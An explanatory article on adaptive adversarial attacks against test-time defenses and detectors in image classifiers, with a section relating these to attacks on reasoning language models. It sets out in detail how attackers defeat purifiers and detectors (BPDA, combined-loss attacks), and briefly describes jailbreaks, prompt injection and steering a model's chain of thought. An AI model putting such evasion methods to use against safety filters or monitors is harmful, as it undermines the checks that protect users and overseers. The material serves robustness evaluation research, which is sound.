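# Adaptive Attacks on Test-Time Defenses in Image Classifiers and What They Imply for Reasoning Language Models

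## What a test-time defense is and how robustness is measured

A test-time defense protects a machine learning model by doing extra computation on each input while the model is in use. For an image classifier, which sorts pictures into classes such as "cat" or "truck", this may mean cleaning the picture first or adjusting the classifier to the picture. People who propose such defenses usually report that fewer attacks succeed against the protected system. This can mean that the system is harder to attack or only that it is harder to evaluate, because a tester whose attack program breaks down on a complicated defense records a failed attack even if the system still has a weakness. The same uncertainty applies to reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, because people also report fewer successful attacks when these models reason for longer.

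### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model get it wrong. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too small to see could arbitrarily alter an image network's prediction. The altered images also tended to fool other networks, including some trained on different data, so an attacker can prepare them on one model and try them on another.

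Measuring robustness requires a more precise limit on the attacker than "too small to see". In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore ask researchers to state a threat model for each defense, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make.

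The usual budget for small color images is 8/255. A digital image stores the strength of each color at each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 allows each number to move up to eight steps up or down, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and every other value in the image can change by up to eight steps at the same time. This budget is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single value.

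The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker limited by it can change some values much more than others. CIFAR-10, the standard test set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Within that budget, an attacker could instead change a single value by half its range.

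Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers are not bound by a perturbation budget. They argue that the budget is still useful because it makes robustness well defined, and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

### The attacker's search

Inside the budget, the attacker has an optimization problem to solve. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the image, $y$ its correct label and $δ$ the perturbation. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the classifier moves away from the correct label, and the attacker looks for

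$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

With up to 17 permitted settings for each of 3,072 values, trying every combination is out of the question. Attackers use the gradient instead, the list of slopes that shows how the loss responds to a small change in each value. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack for this problem:

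$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $α$ is the step size, and $Π$ moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge.

In an image of just two pixels with original values (100, 200), a budget of 8 lets the first pixel range from 92 to 108 and the second from 192 to 208. In this example, the attack has reached (107, 197) after a few steps, and the gradient there is (0.3, −1.2). The attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so a step size of 2 moves the first pixel up to 109 and the second down to 195. Since 109 is above the first pixel's limit, the projection sets it back to 108, and the next image is (108, 195). The attack repeats this, often from several random starting points. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a related attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of the full size ε.

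Mądry and colleagues had good reason to trust PGD on the networks they studied. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. This evidence applies to networks whose gradients help an attack find adversarial examples. A defense can make the gradients unhelpful without removing the adversarial examples, which researchers call gradient masking. PGD then fails even though the network is no more robust.

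### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the fraction of test images that the classifier gets right under every perturbation in the budget. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size; for ℓp budgets the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer. Testers instead run an attack and count the images that the classifier still gets right.

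Suppose a classifier gets 400 of 1,000 test images wrong under attack. Those failures are certain because the tester has the images that caused them. The attack found no errors on the other 600, but a better attack might. The measured accuracy of 60% is therefore an upper bound on the true value. A certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction, gives a lower bound, though often one far below the true value.

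A network's accuracy under a given attack can be much higher than its true robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. The same network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. More recently, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy for one training method under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under a stronger suite of attacks, with perturbations limited to 8/255 in both cases.

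That stronger suite is AutoAttack, which Croce and colleagues chose as the standard test for their public leaderboard. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed to get misclassified: two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and one that works without gradients. AutoAttack needs no tuning, which removes one source of error, but others remain. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) attributes the false sense of security that robustness tests still give to mismatched models, unverified attack code and uneven computing budgets.

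### Adversarial training, the baseline to beat

A static defense is one that its developers fix before use. The chief example is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the right answers on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

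The inner part is the attacker's search described above. The outer part adjusts the network's parameters $θ$ so that even the worst perturbation found does little damage. In practice, training runs PGD on each image in a batch, updates the parameters using the perturbed images, and repeats with the next batch. Once training ends, classifying an image takes no more computation than it would for an ordinary network of the same design.

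On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an ordinarily trained network correctly classifies 94.78% of clean images and 0.0% under attack. The best adversarially trained network, which used 300 million additional synthetic images, gets 93.68% clean and 73.71% under attack. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports slightly higher robustness for a transformer also trained on synthetic images, with 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack. A new defense therefore has to beat about 74 or 75% on this test.

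That level leaves a lot of room for improvement. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the paper behind the leading RobustBench entry, estimates from a small test that people would average about 90% on the attacked images. The participants saw only the images that the network had misclassified, and the study assumed that they would have got the rest right. Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found an average gap of 7.6 points at this budget between adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and ordinary ones of the same or a closely related design.

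MeanSparse, the second entry on the leaderboard, lost its small measured gain over this baseline under an attack designed for it. MeanSparse takes the best adversarially trained network and adds operators that suppress small variations in its internal features. Under AutoAttack, the modified network scored 75.28%, about 1.5 percentage points above the unmodified network's 73.71%. An attack fitted to the added operators then lowered the score to 73.10%. This attack used BPDA, a technique that replaces the operators with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients. Both 73.10% and 73.71% are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so it is not certain which network is more robust, but these results no longer support an improvement. Bunzel's comparison still lists the AutoAttack score of 75.28% and ranks MeanSparse as the most robust model.

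### Purification and model adaptation

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal et al., 2022) sorts test-time defenses by what they change. Purification changes the input, so the system computes $f(p(x))$ instead of $f(x)$, where $p$ is a procedure meant to remove the perturbation. Model adaptation changes the classifier to suit the input, giving $f_{θ(x)}(x)$.

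Purification methods differ mostly in how they decide what a clean image looks like:

- One takes the classifier's own first guess and shifts the image, in two gradient steps, so that the classifier becomes more confident in that guess. Its designers meant this to cancel an attacker's efforts to lower the confidence.
- Another makes two altered copies of the image and searches for a small correction that brings the classifier's outputs on them into agreement. It repeats the search for eleven correction sizes and keeps the best.
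- A third adds random noise and has a separate network remove it over ten steps. It does this ten times and averages the predictions.

Diffusion purification, which uses a full image generator as the denoiser, is a larger version of the same idea.

Model adaptation can change a network's parameters, stored quantities such as the averages it uses to normalize its internal signals, or its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes. One defense adds a small offset to the activations at every layer and optimizes the offsets for each image, so that the activations stay close to a simpler, lower-dimensional description of them. A designer can also make inference itself iterative. In a neural ordinary differential equation, a numerical solver computes a layer's output by following an equation forward in time. If the equation has stable resting points, a slightly disturbed input should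 end up at the same point as the undisturbed one.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues examined nine defenses and found four building blocks in them. All nine use an iterative algorithm, and some take as many as 40 gradient steps per image. Seven use an auxiliary network. Three use randomness, so the same image can be classified differently on different runs, and one uses external images as well as the input.

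It is reasonable to expect some benefit from test-time defenses. Adapting a model at test time had already helped with natural disturbances such as blur and noise, and a defense that responds to each input can adjust in ways a static network can't.

Each building block also makes the defense harder to test. A long iteration may contain steps that have no gradient, or its gradient may vanish or explode on the way back to the pixels. Randomness makes any single gradient unreliable, so the tester has to average over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). The nine defenses also took between 2 and 518 times as long to run as the bare classifier. At the upper end, a 100-step attack on one image takes about as much compute as 50,000 ordinary classifications, even before averaging over any randomness. A tester with limited compute will cut the attack short, which gives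 a high upper bound on the defense's robustness.

RobustBench's rules exclude classifiers that run an optimization loop during inference, randomized classifiers, and classifiers whose gradients are zero. In the RobustBench paper, Croce and colleagues argue that such defenses, unless they come with a certificate, often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. They also knew of no standard test that worked well across these defenses. Each test-time defense therefore has to be tested with an attack designed for it, called an adaptive attack. The fair comparison is with the defense's base model under an equally strong attack, since many of these defenses start from a network that adversarial training has already made robust.

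### Reasoning models

Language models produce text piece by piece, and they often do better on hard questions when they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. This began as a prompting technique. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes how a user shows the model a few worked examples with explanations, and the model then explains its next answer too and more often gets it right. Developers have since trained models, called reasoning models, to do this without examples in the prompt. The longer a reasoning model writes before it answers, the more inference-time compute it uses on that input.

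Two kinds of attack matter most here. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its rules, for instance by producing harmful content it would normally refuse to write. Prompt injection hides hostile instructions in material, such as a web page or a message in a shared channel, that the model reads while doing a job for someone else. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reported that several kinds of attack on OpenAI's reasoning models succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer, and it pointed to test-time methods for images as related work.

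Test-time defenses in image classifiers resemble reasoning models because both perform an intermediate computation on the input before producing an answer. A purifier converts the attacked image into another image, which the classifier then labels, and a reasoning model generates a chain of thought from the attacked prompt before it replies. An attack that ignores this intermediate step may fail only because it was designed for a system without one. An attacker who accounts for the step can try to steer it, since the whole step depends on the input.

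Robustness is harder to measure in language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that text has no counterpart to the 8/255 budget. Any input counts as a possible jailbreak, "harmful" has no formal definition, and testers commonly use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Gradients are also less useful because text changes in whole words or word fragments, while pixel values can shift by tiny amounts. Human experts still found stronger attacks than automated search did. Readers also can't count on outsiders to correct a mistaken claim. Adaptive attacks defeated more than 50 published defenses in earlier research, but *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) predicts less of this re-testing for language models, because the models are expensive to run and the attacks on them are inefficient.

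## Attacking the defense and the classifier as one system

An adaptive attack begins with writing down everything that happens between the image and the label. With a purifier $T$ in front of the classifier $f$, the attacker faces the combined system

$$F(x) = f(T(x)),$$

and the tester has to look for perturbations that make $F$ fail. Many published evaluations instead looked for perturbations that made $f$ fail and then checked whether $T$ removed them. That only measures how the defense copes with an attacker who doesn't know it is there.

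The two searches follow different gradients. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x L\big(F(x),y\big) = J_T(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=T(x)},$$

where the Jacobian $J_T(x)$ lists how each value in the cleaned image responds to each value in the original. An attack on $f$ alone leaves out the Jacobian, so it has no information about which changes will survive the cleaning. It also computes the gradient at $x$, an image that the classifier in the defended system never receives.

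Blurring is a simple example. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested a defense that replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier alone and then blurred the results, 80% of the adversarial examples stopped working, and making them survive took about three times as much distortion. But averaging over a fixed block is equivalent to adding a convolutional layer, so the blur and the classifier together are a slightly deeper network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked that network directly, they needed no more distortion on average than without the blur.

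Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found the same with a more elaborate purifier in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The purifier rewrites the image as a sum of waves, keeps only the strongest ones and rebuilds the image from them. Its designers reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, against an attacker who could change 55 pixels. That accuracy was suspicious because changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a different digit. Every step of the purifier had a gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues placed it in front of the classifier as an ordinary layer and ran an existing attack on the combination. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for a network with no defense.

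An attack can also include the defense at the wrong stage. One purifier blends the input with each of 15 other images and averages the classifier's outputs on the blends. An attack that ignored the blending left 63.4% accuracy. The designers' adaptive attack, which averaged several finished perturbations, left about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues instead sent the gradient through the whole blending procedure at each of 50 steps, which lowered accuracy to 43.9%, close to the base model's 42.5% without the purifier.

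### What the attacker may know

In their study of nine test-time defenses, Croce and colleagues give the attacker white-box access to the whole defense, including every auxiliary network. If the defense compares the input with a fixed set of stored images, the attacker may have those too; if not, it can try to infer what kind of images they are. If the defense processes images in batches, the attacker may control one image or the whole batch. If the defense is randomized, the attacker lacks only the current state of the random number generator.

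Randomness warrants different treatment from parameters and code, which stay the same from one input to the next, so an attacker who obtains them once can use them against every later input. Keeping them secret may delay this, but it does not make the classifier more robust. The system can make a random draw after the attacker submits the image, so the attacker cannot use that draw to design the perturbation. The attacker still knows how the system makes its draws and can look for a perturbation that works on most of them.

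Testers sometimes fix the random seed to measure how much of a defense's effect comes from randomness. Croce and colleagues did this for one randomized purifier. The defended classifier's accuracy under attack was 58.4% with the randomness and 56.4% with the seed fixed, so randomness contributed only about two points.

Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge for attacks on detectors, which are defenses that reject suspicious images:

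- A zero-knowledge attacker attacks the bare classifier and doesn't know that a detector exists.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and the training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute, attacks it and hopes that the results transfer.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker is a white-box attacker who attacks the classifier and the detector together.

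Stopping the zero-knowledge attacker is the easiest of the three tests for a detector, and a detector that fails it will fail the other two as well.

### Closed-loop control

Chen, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*, proposed closed-loop control, the defense mentioned earlier that adds small offsets to a network's activations. They assume that the activations for clean images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full activation space, and that adversarial perturbations push them off it. Before deployment, they fit an embedding $E_t$ for each layer $t$, which compresses the activations $x_t$ onto the surface and expands them again. One version uses principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which clean activations vary most. The difference between $x_t$ and $E_t(x_t)$ measures how far the activations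 have strayed from the surface.

At test time, the defense chooses the offset $u_t$ for each layer by minimizing

$$\sum_t \Big( \|E_t(x_t)-x_t\|_2^2 + u_t^{\top} R\, u_t \Big),$$

where the matrix $R$ penalizes large offsets. The offsets start at zero. The defense runs the image through the network, sends gradients back to adjust the offsets, repeats this several times and makes its prediction with the final values.

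Chen and colleagues also analyzed a simplified network with no nonlinear steps. When its weight matrices are orthogonal, meaning that they preserve lengths and angles, the squared error left after $t$ layers is

$$\alpha^{2t}\,\|z^{\perp}\|_2^2 + \|z^{\parallel}\|_2^2.$$

Here $z^{\perp}$ is the part of the perturbation that points off the surface, $z^{\parallel}$ is the part that runs along it, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the penalty on offsets. With $\alpha = 0.5$, five layers divide the off-surface term by about 1,000, but no number of layers reduces the along-surface term. Only an attacker who knows about the defense therefore has a reason to keep the perturbation on the surface.

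Closed-loop control reportedly raised the accuracy of an ordinary 20-layer CIFAR-10 network under PGD from 0% to 50% at a budget of 2/255. With the PCA version, accuracy fell to 31% at 4/255 and 11% at 8/255. Croce and colleagues retested the strongest of these results, the 50% at 2/255.

The trained network wasn't public, so they trained their own and searched for settings that the paper hadn't documented. Their version classified 89.1% of clean images correctly. They ran 20 steps of PGD against the undefended network, gave the resulting images to the defended one and measured 34.5% accuracy. Neither attack accounted for the defense, so adaptive attacks don't explain the gap between 50% and 34.5%. Later attacks should be compared with the 34.5% figure.

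According to Croce and colleagues, the designers had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because the attacker would have to steer the offsets toward zero. Zero offsets would switch the defense off, but the attacker only needs a wrong label, which the network can give with the offsets at any value. The designers also argued that the gradient of the whole optimization was too hard to calculate. An attacker can manage with a rough gradient, because running the real defense on the finished image shows whether the attack worked.

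Croce and colleagues approximated the gradient by treating the defense's final offsets as constants added to the activations. The attack computed the gradient of the last forward pass, ignoring that a change to the image would also change the offsets. With this gradient, the same 20 steps of PGD lowered the accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes lowered it to 5.6%. The undefended network's accuracy was 0%, so closed-loop control added at most 5.6 points in this test. Each prediction took five forward and four backward passes instead of a single forward pass.

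### Folding a detector into the classifier

The need to attack the whole system is clearest when the defense is a detector. The attacker needs an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts, but an attack on the classifier alone addresses only the first requirement. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from the first seven papers on such defenses. They attacked some of these by combining the classifier and the detector into a single classifier with an extra class for adversarial images.

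Suppose the classifier has $N$ classes. Let $Z_F(x)_i$ be its logit for class $i$, the raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities. Let $Z_D(x)$ be the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector flags the image. The combined classifier is

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{if } i \le N,\\[2pt] \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{if } i = N+1. \end{cases}$$

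If an image has class scores of 2, 5 and 1 and the detector's logit is 0.4, the extra class scores 1.4 × 5 = 7. This is higher than any of the original scores, so $G$ labels the image adversarial. If the detector's logit is −0.3, the extra class scores 3.5 and $G$ returns the classifier's answer. The formula works only if the largest class score is positive. Adding the same constant to every class score can ensure this without changing the classifier's answer.

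The attacker can now use an ordinary attack on $G$. Carlini and Wagner used their own, which minimizes

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x'),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the attacker's chosen class is behind its strongest competitor and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The "adversarial" class is now one of the competitors. If the chosen class wins, the attack has fooled the classifier and passed the detector at once.

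This attack has no fixed budget, so Carlini and Wagner reported the average ℓ2 distortion it needed. A useful detector should force the attacker to make larger changes, ideally large enough for a person to notice.

| Detector | Attacker who doesn't know about it | Attacker who knows everything |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an "adversarial" class | Detects 98.5% on MNIST | Distortion rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
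| Separate network that examines the image | Detects 98% on MNIST | Distortion rises from 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Separate network that examines inner layers | Detects 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Distortion rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| PCA of the image | Works on MNIST; no detectable difference on CIFAR-10 | Fails on MNIST if the attack leaves the later components alone |
| Classifier that uses only the leading PCA components | No result | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
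| PCA of inner layers | First stage detects 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | No separate attack needed |
| Statistical test on whole sets of images | Fails on both datasets | No separate attack needed |
| Density of the last hidden layer's outputs | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Distortion on MNIST rises from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Disagreement between randomized runs | Detects 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Distortion rises from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10 |
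| Blurring | Undoes 80% of low-confidence attacks | Distortion does not rise |

Several detectors failed even against an attacker who knew nothing about them. Their designers had tested them on older, weaker attacks. The network that examines inner layers caught 99% of the images from those attacks but only 81% from the stronger attack, and it also rejected more than a quarter of clean images. High detection rates on MNIST also didn't carry over to the color photographs in CIFAR-10. The detector that examines the image caught 98% of attacks on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it caught only 70% and wrongly flagged 40% of clean images.

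The PCA detector relied on a quirk of MNIST. Its designers noticed that adversarial examples put unusual weight on the later principal components, which account for almost none of the variation in clean images. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the pixels at the borders of MNIST images, which are nearly always exactly zero in clean images but which ordinary attacks change slightly. An attacker can leave those pixels unchanged. In CIFAR-10, which has no such borders, the difference between clean and adversarial images disappeared.

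None of the ten detectors stopped the fully informed attacker. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner could fool every detector with adversarial examples that people could not tell from the originals. On MNIST, the two detectors that most increased the distortion an attack needed raised it close to the point where people begin to notice. One of these two, which uses randomization, was the only detector that they did not consider completely broken.

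Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on the randomized detector failed. That detector runs the classifier 30 times with random parts of the network switched off, and it flags images on which the outputs vary too much. The attack used a combined function like $G$, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The detector's score depended on probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no value of $c$ kept the two terms of the attack in balance. Carlini and Wagner then dropped the combined function, drew several fixed versions of the randomized network, and looked for one image that all of them would give the attacker's label. This succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, the detector would have appeared to withstand an informed attacker more than half the time.

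Hiding the trained detector gave very little protection in two cases, because an attacker with limited knowledge did almost as well as an informed one. For the retrained classifier, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained a defended model on each half, and attacked the second model with images made on the first. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with an average distortion of 5.3, compared with 98% and 5.1 for the same kind of transfer between two undefended models. Against the density detector, an attacker with only 5% of the training data needed no more distortion than one who knew everything.

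### Combining weak detectors

A designer might hope that several weak detectors would cover for one another. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with three of the ten: the network that examines the image, the network that examines inner layers, and the density test. Their system rejected an image if any one of the three flagged it. In the notation above, the combined detector is the maximum of the individual logits,

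$$D(x) = \max_j D_j(x),$$

and it takes the place of $Z_D$ in the formula for $G$. The attacker's problem keeps the same form however many detectors the designer adds. The average distortion rose from 0.11 without any detector to 0.18 with all three, and the changes were still invisible.

He and colleagues suspected that an image made to pass one detector often passes the others too. Images built against the network that examines the image also fooled the density test 96% of the time and the inner-layer network 43% of the time. Images built against the density test transferred less well, fooling the two networks only 18% and 21% of the time. The 96% is partly because the density test works poorly on CIFAR-10, where Carlini and Wagner had found that it failed even against an uninformed attacker. The experiment shows that these three detectors' weaknesses overlap too much for combining them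 to help, but leaves open whether detectors with different weaknesses would do better.

He and colleagues also tested a detector whose parts were meant to complement each other. Feature squeezing classifies the original image, a copy with fewer colors and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the three outputs differ too much. Reducing the colors should remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should remove large changes to a few. On MNIST, fooling the full detector required an average distortion of 4.76, compared with 3.86 for color reduction alone and 1.38 for no defense. On CIFAR-10, the full detector required 0.601, less than the 0.945 for color reduction alone. Adding checks should not make the system easier to fool, so the attack on color reduction probably missed smaller perturbations that would have worked. The measured distortion is only an upper bound on the smallest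 distortion that would succeed, just as measured accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest attack.

### Detectors that had passed an adaptive test

Almost no new defense came with an adaptive evaluation in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. To see whether these evaluations were good enough, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences, five of which included a detector. They got past all thirteen, and the designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

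One of the five adds random noise to the input and rejects it if the logits change too much. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and it had held up against PGD averaged over the noise. Tramèr and colleagues split its test score into two parts. One part is large when noise easily changes the predicted class, as it does for images near the boundary between two classes. The other is large when the classifier is unusually confident. The detector catches both attacks that minimize the perturbation, which end up near the boundary, and PGD, which makes the classifier abnormally confident.

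A clean image has neither peculiarity. The attack therefore picked a clean image $x_t$ from another class and minimized

$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

where $z$ is the full list of logits. This makes the adversarial example look to the detector like an ordinary member of the wrong class. It always fooled the classifier, and the detector flagged only 17% of the images, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector flagged none, which is fewer than it flags among clean images. The designers had averaged over the noise as well, but their attack still maximized the usual loss and so still produced overconfident images.

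A second detector of this kind checked for both peculiarities explicitly. It accepted an image only if noise left the prediction almost unchanged and a gradient attack could change the label within a few steps, as it can for most clean images. The designers attacked it by optimizing a sum of four loss terms, which is hard because one term can dominate the others. Tramèr and colleagues used a much simpler attack. They made a high-confidence adversarial example and searched along the straight line between it and the original image for a point that met both requirements. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with no detections.

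A similar case comes from speech recognition, where a detector transcribes part of a recording separately and checks that the result matches the beginning of the full transcript. The designers tried nearly the right attack, which used one loss for the full recording and one for the part, but it sometimes failed even with no limit on the distortion. They should have suspected a flaw in the attack, since an attacker who may replace the whole recording must eventually succeed. Tramèr and colleagues wrote their own version, which succeeded every time. The median distortion rose only from 41 to 46 on a scale with 65,536 steps.

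The most careful of the five designs partly withstood the attack. It uses adversarial training to give each class its own detector, and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives it a low score. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the score of whichever wrong class's detector was highest. This could use the perturbation budget on a detector that had no effect, because the defense checks only the predicted class's detector. Tramèr and colleagues fixed one target class at a time and raised only that class's detector score. At a 5% false alarm rate, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 dropped from 30% to 11%. In a variant that classifies with the detectors alone, it dropped from 55% to 37%, which is below what ordinary adversarial training achieves. More steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, and Tramèr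 and colleagues thought it unlikely that a better attack would lower these figures much further.

These designers had all the tools they needed, but most of their attacks lacked a loss that rises only when the attacker gets closer to beating the whole system. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated attack can replace designing such a loss, because for any fixed attack someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it.

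### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Designers often turned to detection because it seemed easier than classifying attacked images correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this advantage is limited. A detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and, for every perturbed version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects it. Tramèr showed that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2, with no more errors than the detector makes.

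Given a possibly perturbed image $\hat{x}$, the classifier runs the detector and returns the label if the detector accepts. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

To see why this works, suppose ε is 8/255 and an attacker has moved a clean image $x$ by at most 4/255. The search covers every image within 4/255 of the attacked one, including $x$ itself, which the detector accepts, so the search always finds an accepted image. That image is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 away from $x$. Within that distance the detector never accepts an image with a wrong label, so the label must be correct. The same argument shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

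Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε, by rejecting any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. Conversion in this direction lowers clean accuracy, because the detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier was not robust. Apart from that loss and the computation involved, the option to reject doubles the perturbation budget a model can withstand.

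This lets readers check a detection claim before anyone has attacked the detector. Tramèr took 14 published detectors and compared each claim with the best known robust accuracy at half the distance. Many papers gave their error rates separately, so he added them up to get the worst case. One CIFAR-10 detector had a 5% error rate on clean images, a false alarm rate of up to 20%, and missed up to 19% of attacks at an ℓ2 distance of 4. That leaves at least 56% robust accuracy, which implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best known classifier reached 10%. The detector's designers had evaluated it with adaptive attacks. Of the 14 claims, 12 implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art, and none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough.

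A detector can pass this check without being robust. The noise test that Tramèr and colleagues reduced to a 0% detection rate was one of the two detectors whose claims looked plausible, because its implied accuracy of 66% at 4/255 was below the 79% that the best classifier then achieved.

Failing the check doesn't prove a claim false either. The classifier in the proof has to search a ball of images for one that the detector accepts, which is computationally intractable for a neural network. The claim is implausible only if a classifier with unlimited computing time at test time would still be hard to make robust. Tramèr says that this is not known, but gives some evidence that robustness is limited by data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images but loses its robustness on new ones. A proof for a simplified problem with two bell-shaped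 clusters of data shows that robustness takes more examples regardless of computing power. The theorem also needs a true distance measure, so it does not cover attacks that paste a patch onto part of an image.

Certified defenses come close to the predicted factor of two. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. The classifier had 33% at 8/255, and the detector had 32% at 16/255.

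## Getting a usable gradient through an iterative defense

Attacking a purifier and a classifier as one system requires a gradient through both, but rounding, random draws and long loops in the purifier can make that gradient zero, noisy or wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that a defense's design makes unavoidable. It identifies three kinds (shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients) and gives a remedy for each.

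### Shattered gradients and BPDA

A shattered gradient is missing or incorrect, usually because the defense contains a step that has no useful slope. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10, and one pixel has the value 122. The classifier receives 120. It also receives 120 if the pixel changes to 121 or 123, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. PGD therefore leaves this pixel unchanged.

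Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defense forward and uses a differentiable stand-in only to compute the gradient. If a purifier $T$ returns an image close to the one it received, the stand-in can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The attack then uses

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(T(x)),y\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=T(x)}.$$

Suppose the loss for this pixel is $L(z)=(z-100)^2/100$, where $z$ is the rounded value. At 120 the loss is 4 and its slope is 0.4. BPDA also uses 0.4 as the slope for the unrounded value of 122, so a step of size 2 moves the pixel to 124. The classifier still receives 120, so the loss is still 4. The next step reaches 126, which rounds to 130, and the loss jumps to 9. The pixel has moved by 4, within a budget of 8.

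The forward pass has to keep the real rounding. Without it, the program would compute a loss of 5.76 at 124, when the defended classifier's loss there is still 4. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely against one purifier and was many times less effective against another defense. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an attack with correct gradients, because its gradients are slightly inaccurate.

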